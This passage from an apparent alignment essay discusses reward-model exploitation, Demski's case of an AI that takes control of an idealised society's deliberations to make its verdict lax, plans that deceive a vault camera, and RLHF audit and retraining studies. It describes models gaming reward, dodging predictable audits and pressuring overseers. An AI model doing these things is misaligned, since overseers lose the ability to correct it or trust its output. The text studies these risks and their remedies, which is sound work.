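A critic replied that designers who try to give an agent the right values directly face much the same risk. For example, they might mistakenly reward it for pictures of diamonds and end up with an agent that fills the world with pictures. The child who values hard work might instead have learned to value difficult courses, and take harder and harder ones while his grades get worse. The critic also argued that an evaluator can make errors as long as the agent can't exploit them.

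Turner answered that an agent with slightly wrong values still doesn't look for the flaws in them, but the critic wasn't convinced. An agent that wants to make diamonds more cheaply, for instance, may have to decide how many impurities a diamond can contain. Every cheaper process it considers then tests the limits of its concept of a diamond, even if it isn't trying to cheat. Another commenter added that an agent that avoids fooling itself does so by its own standards, so it might consider a plan clever when its programmers would call it an exploit.

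For the assistant, the most doubtful premise seems to be that the agent cares only about the score. Turner says that someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't exploiting his own sense of fun. It would be different if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. Similarly, an assistant that drafts a few reports and uses its approval model to choose among them isn't exploiting the model, although it may still choose the padded report if it happens to draft one. It would be exploiting the model if it studied it to find out what the model overrates.

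In most of the current evidence, models learned to exploit errors in training but showed no sign of studying the evaluator. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of responses with similar gold reward but very different proxy reward. They found a lot of structured formatting and bullet points, but no text addressed to the grader. But these models were small, and a more capable one might be able to reason about its evaluator.

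### When the overseer's reasoning contains the agent

An agent that can't calculate its overseer's verdict exactly may treat its own choice as evidence about that verdict. Demski gives the example of an AI whose exact copy could take control of an ideal society's deliberations. If the AI decides to take control, that is evidence that the copy does too, and that the society's verdict will be easy to satisfy.

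The AI's choice doesn't cause the verdict, so a causal influence diagram may show no path from one to the other, and the path criterion can miss this incentive. A similar incentive could arise in practical proposals such as Christiano's bootstrapping scheme, where the hypothetical Hugh consults a copy of Arthur before he rates an action. Arthur might reason that if he adopts a policy of persuading Hugh to approve of everything, the copy will have the same policy and his own actions will get high ratings.

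Suppose the verdict can be strict, giving 7 to honest work and 1 to taking control, or lax, giving 10 to everything. The AI thinks the verdict will be lax if it takes control and strict if it doesn't. If it treats its choice as evidence about the verdict, it expects a score of 10 for taking control and 7 for honest work.

Under Demski's remedy of ignoring this influence, the AI would score an action $a$ as

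$$\sum_v P(v)\, v(a) \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \sum_v P(v \mid a)\, v(a),$$

where $v$ is a possible verdict. If the AI starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the verdict is lax, honest work is worth $0.9 \times 7 + 0.1 \times 10 = 7.3$ and taking control is worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$. The chance of a lax verdict adds the same amount to both, so it can't tempt the AI to take control.

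This resembles *causal decision theory*, in which an agent considers only what its action would cause, not what the action is evidence for. The simpler remedy would be to ensure that the imagined society never builds copies of the AI. Demski rejects this because he doesn't want the AI's safety to depend on what people do in their deliberations. He also warns that his account is probably too neat.

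The remedy has a limit that appeared earlier in Christiano's work. Ignoring the influence of the AI's present choice doesn't repair an estimate that is already corrupt. An AI that strongly expected corruption could still choose to take control if a corrupted verdict would favour that over honest work, instead of scoring the two equally.

### Plans the overseer can't understand

An accurate model of the overseer also reproduces the limits of their knowledge. Byrnes imagines an AI trying to invent advanced nanotechnology that considers a physics idea its overseer has never heard of. The overseer can't judge whether the idea is worth exploring, so an accurate model of their judgment can't help the AI decide. An overseer in the world could at least wait and see whether the finished device works.

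If the model gives low scores to everything it doesn't understand, the agent can't use its best ideas. If it gives high scores to unfamiliar ideas that come with a good explanation, the agent has a reason to produce persuasive explanations. Christiano proposes giving the hypothetical overseer more time, more assistants and smaller decisions to judge. This works only if people can divide the idea into parts they understand.

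A critic of Byrnes suggested that people may face a similar limit, and that some of the most intelligent people may choose mathematics over philosophy or long-term strategy because mathematical work is easier for others to check. Byrnes thought this was only part of the explanation, since some people enjoy thinking about numbers.

In the vault example, people can judge a plan without understanding all of it. They may not understand thousands of movements of the machinery, but they understand the question of whether a camera shows what is really in the room. If the reporter answers "no", they can reject the plan without working out how it deceives the camera. This makes the overseer's job much easier, but only if the reporter is a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues also worry that plans nobody understands may be very effective, which would give people strong incentives to build systems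 that use them despite the risk.

### A model that nobody corrects

An approval model's errors remain until somebody compares the model with real people. Designers can use the overseer's rating of 3 for the padded report to correct the model's 9. If they retrain the model on that rating and its score for the padded report falls below 7, the assistant will send the honest report next time. If they never check what real people think, the assistant can keep sending padded reports indefinitely.

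Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much fresh feedback should help. If designers split the same total optimization into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model before each, the gold reward should increase by $\beta d \log k$, assuming $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of retraining, with a larger reward model again standing in for people. The proxies became harder to exploit, but the improvement slowed after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method they tried. Training each new proxy on all the preferences collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones.

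Starting each round from the original language model was reliable, but models that carried over what they had learned in earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Correcting the approval model may therefore not be enough if the agent has already learned bad behavior.

Designers can also check individual responses during training. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, some responses received the gold reward instead of the proxy reward, along with a penalty if the proxy had overrated them by too much. The researchers varied the audit rate while keeping the expected penalty the same. Rare audits with large penalties barely helped, but auditing 20% of responses instead of 2% raised the trained model's win rate, as judged by other language models, by about 4 percentage points.

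Auditing random responses worked as well per audit as auditing suspicious ones. When audits targeted responses above a threshold, slightly more responses than expected fell just below it, which may be an early sign that models learn to avoid a predictable check.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that takes fewer resources. They measure how likely a model that can't see the rubric is to write the answers it would give if it could. In their experiments, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score kept rising until the end or nearly the end, so it did not work as a warning sign. Designers could use such a measure to decide when to stop training and consult people again.

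But consulting people brings back an overseer inside the world. If the assistant had sent the pressuring report and designers had retrained the model on the resulting 10, the model would have learned to approve of pressure. An assistant that foresaw the retraining could also have a reason to apply pressure now, unless its designers used one of the learning methods described earlier, which the agent doesn't steer. Random audits by people with no prior dealings with the assistant would provide cleaner corrections, although the auditors would still have to read the report they were judging, and it could influence them.
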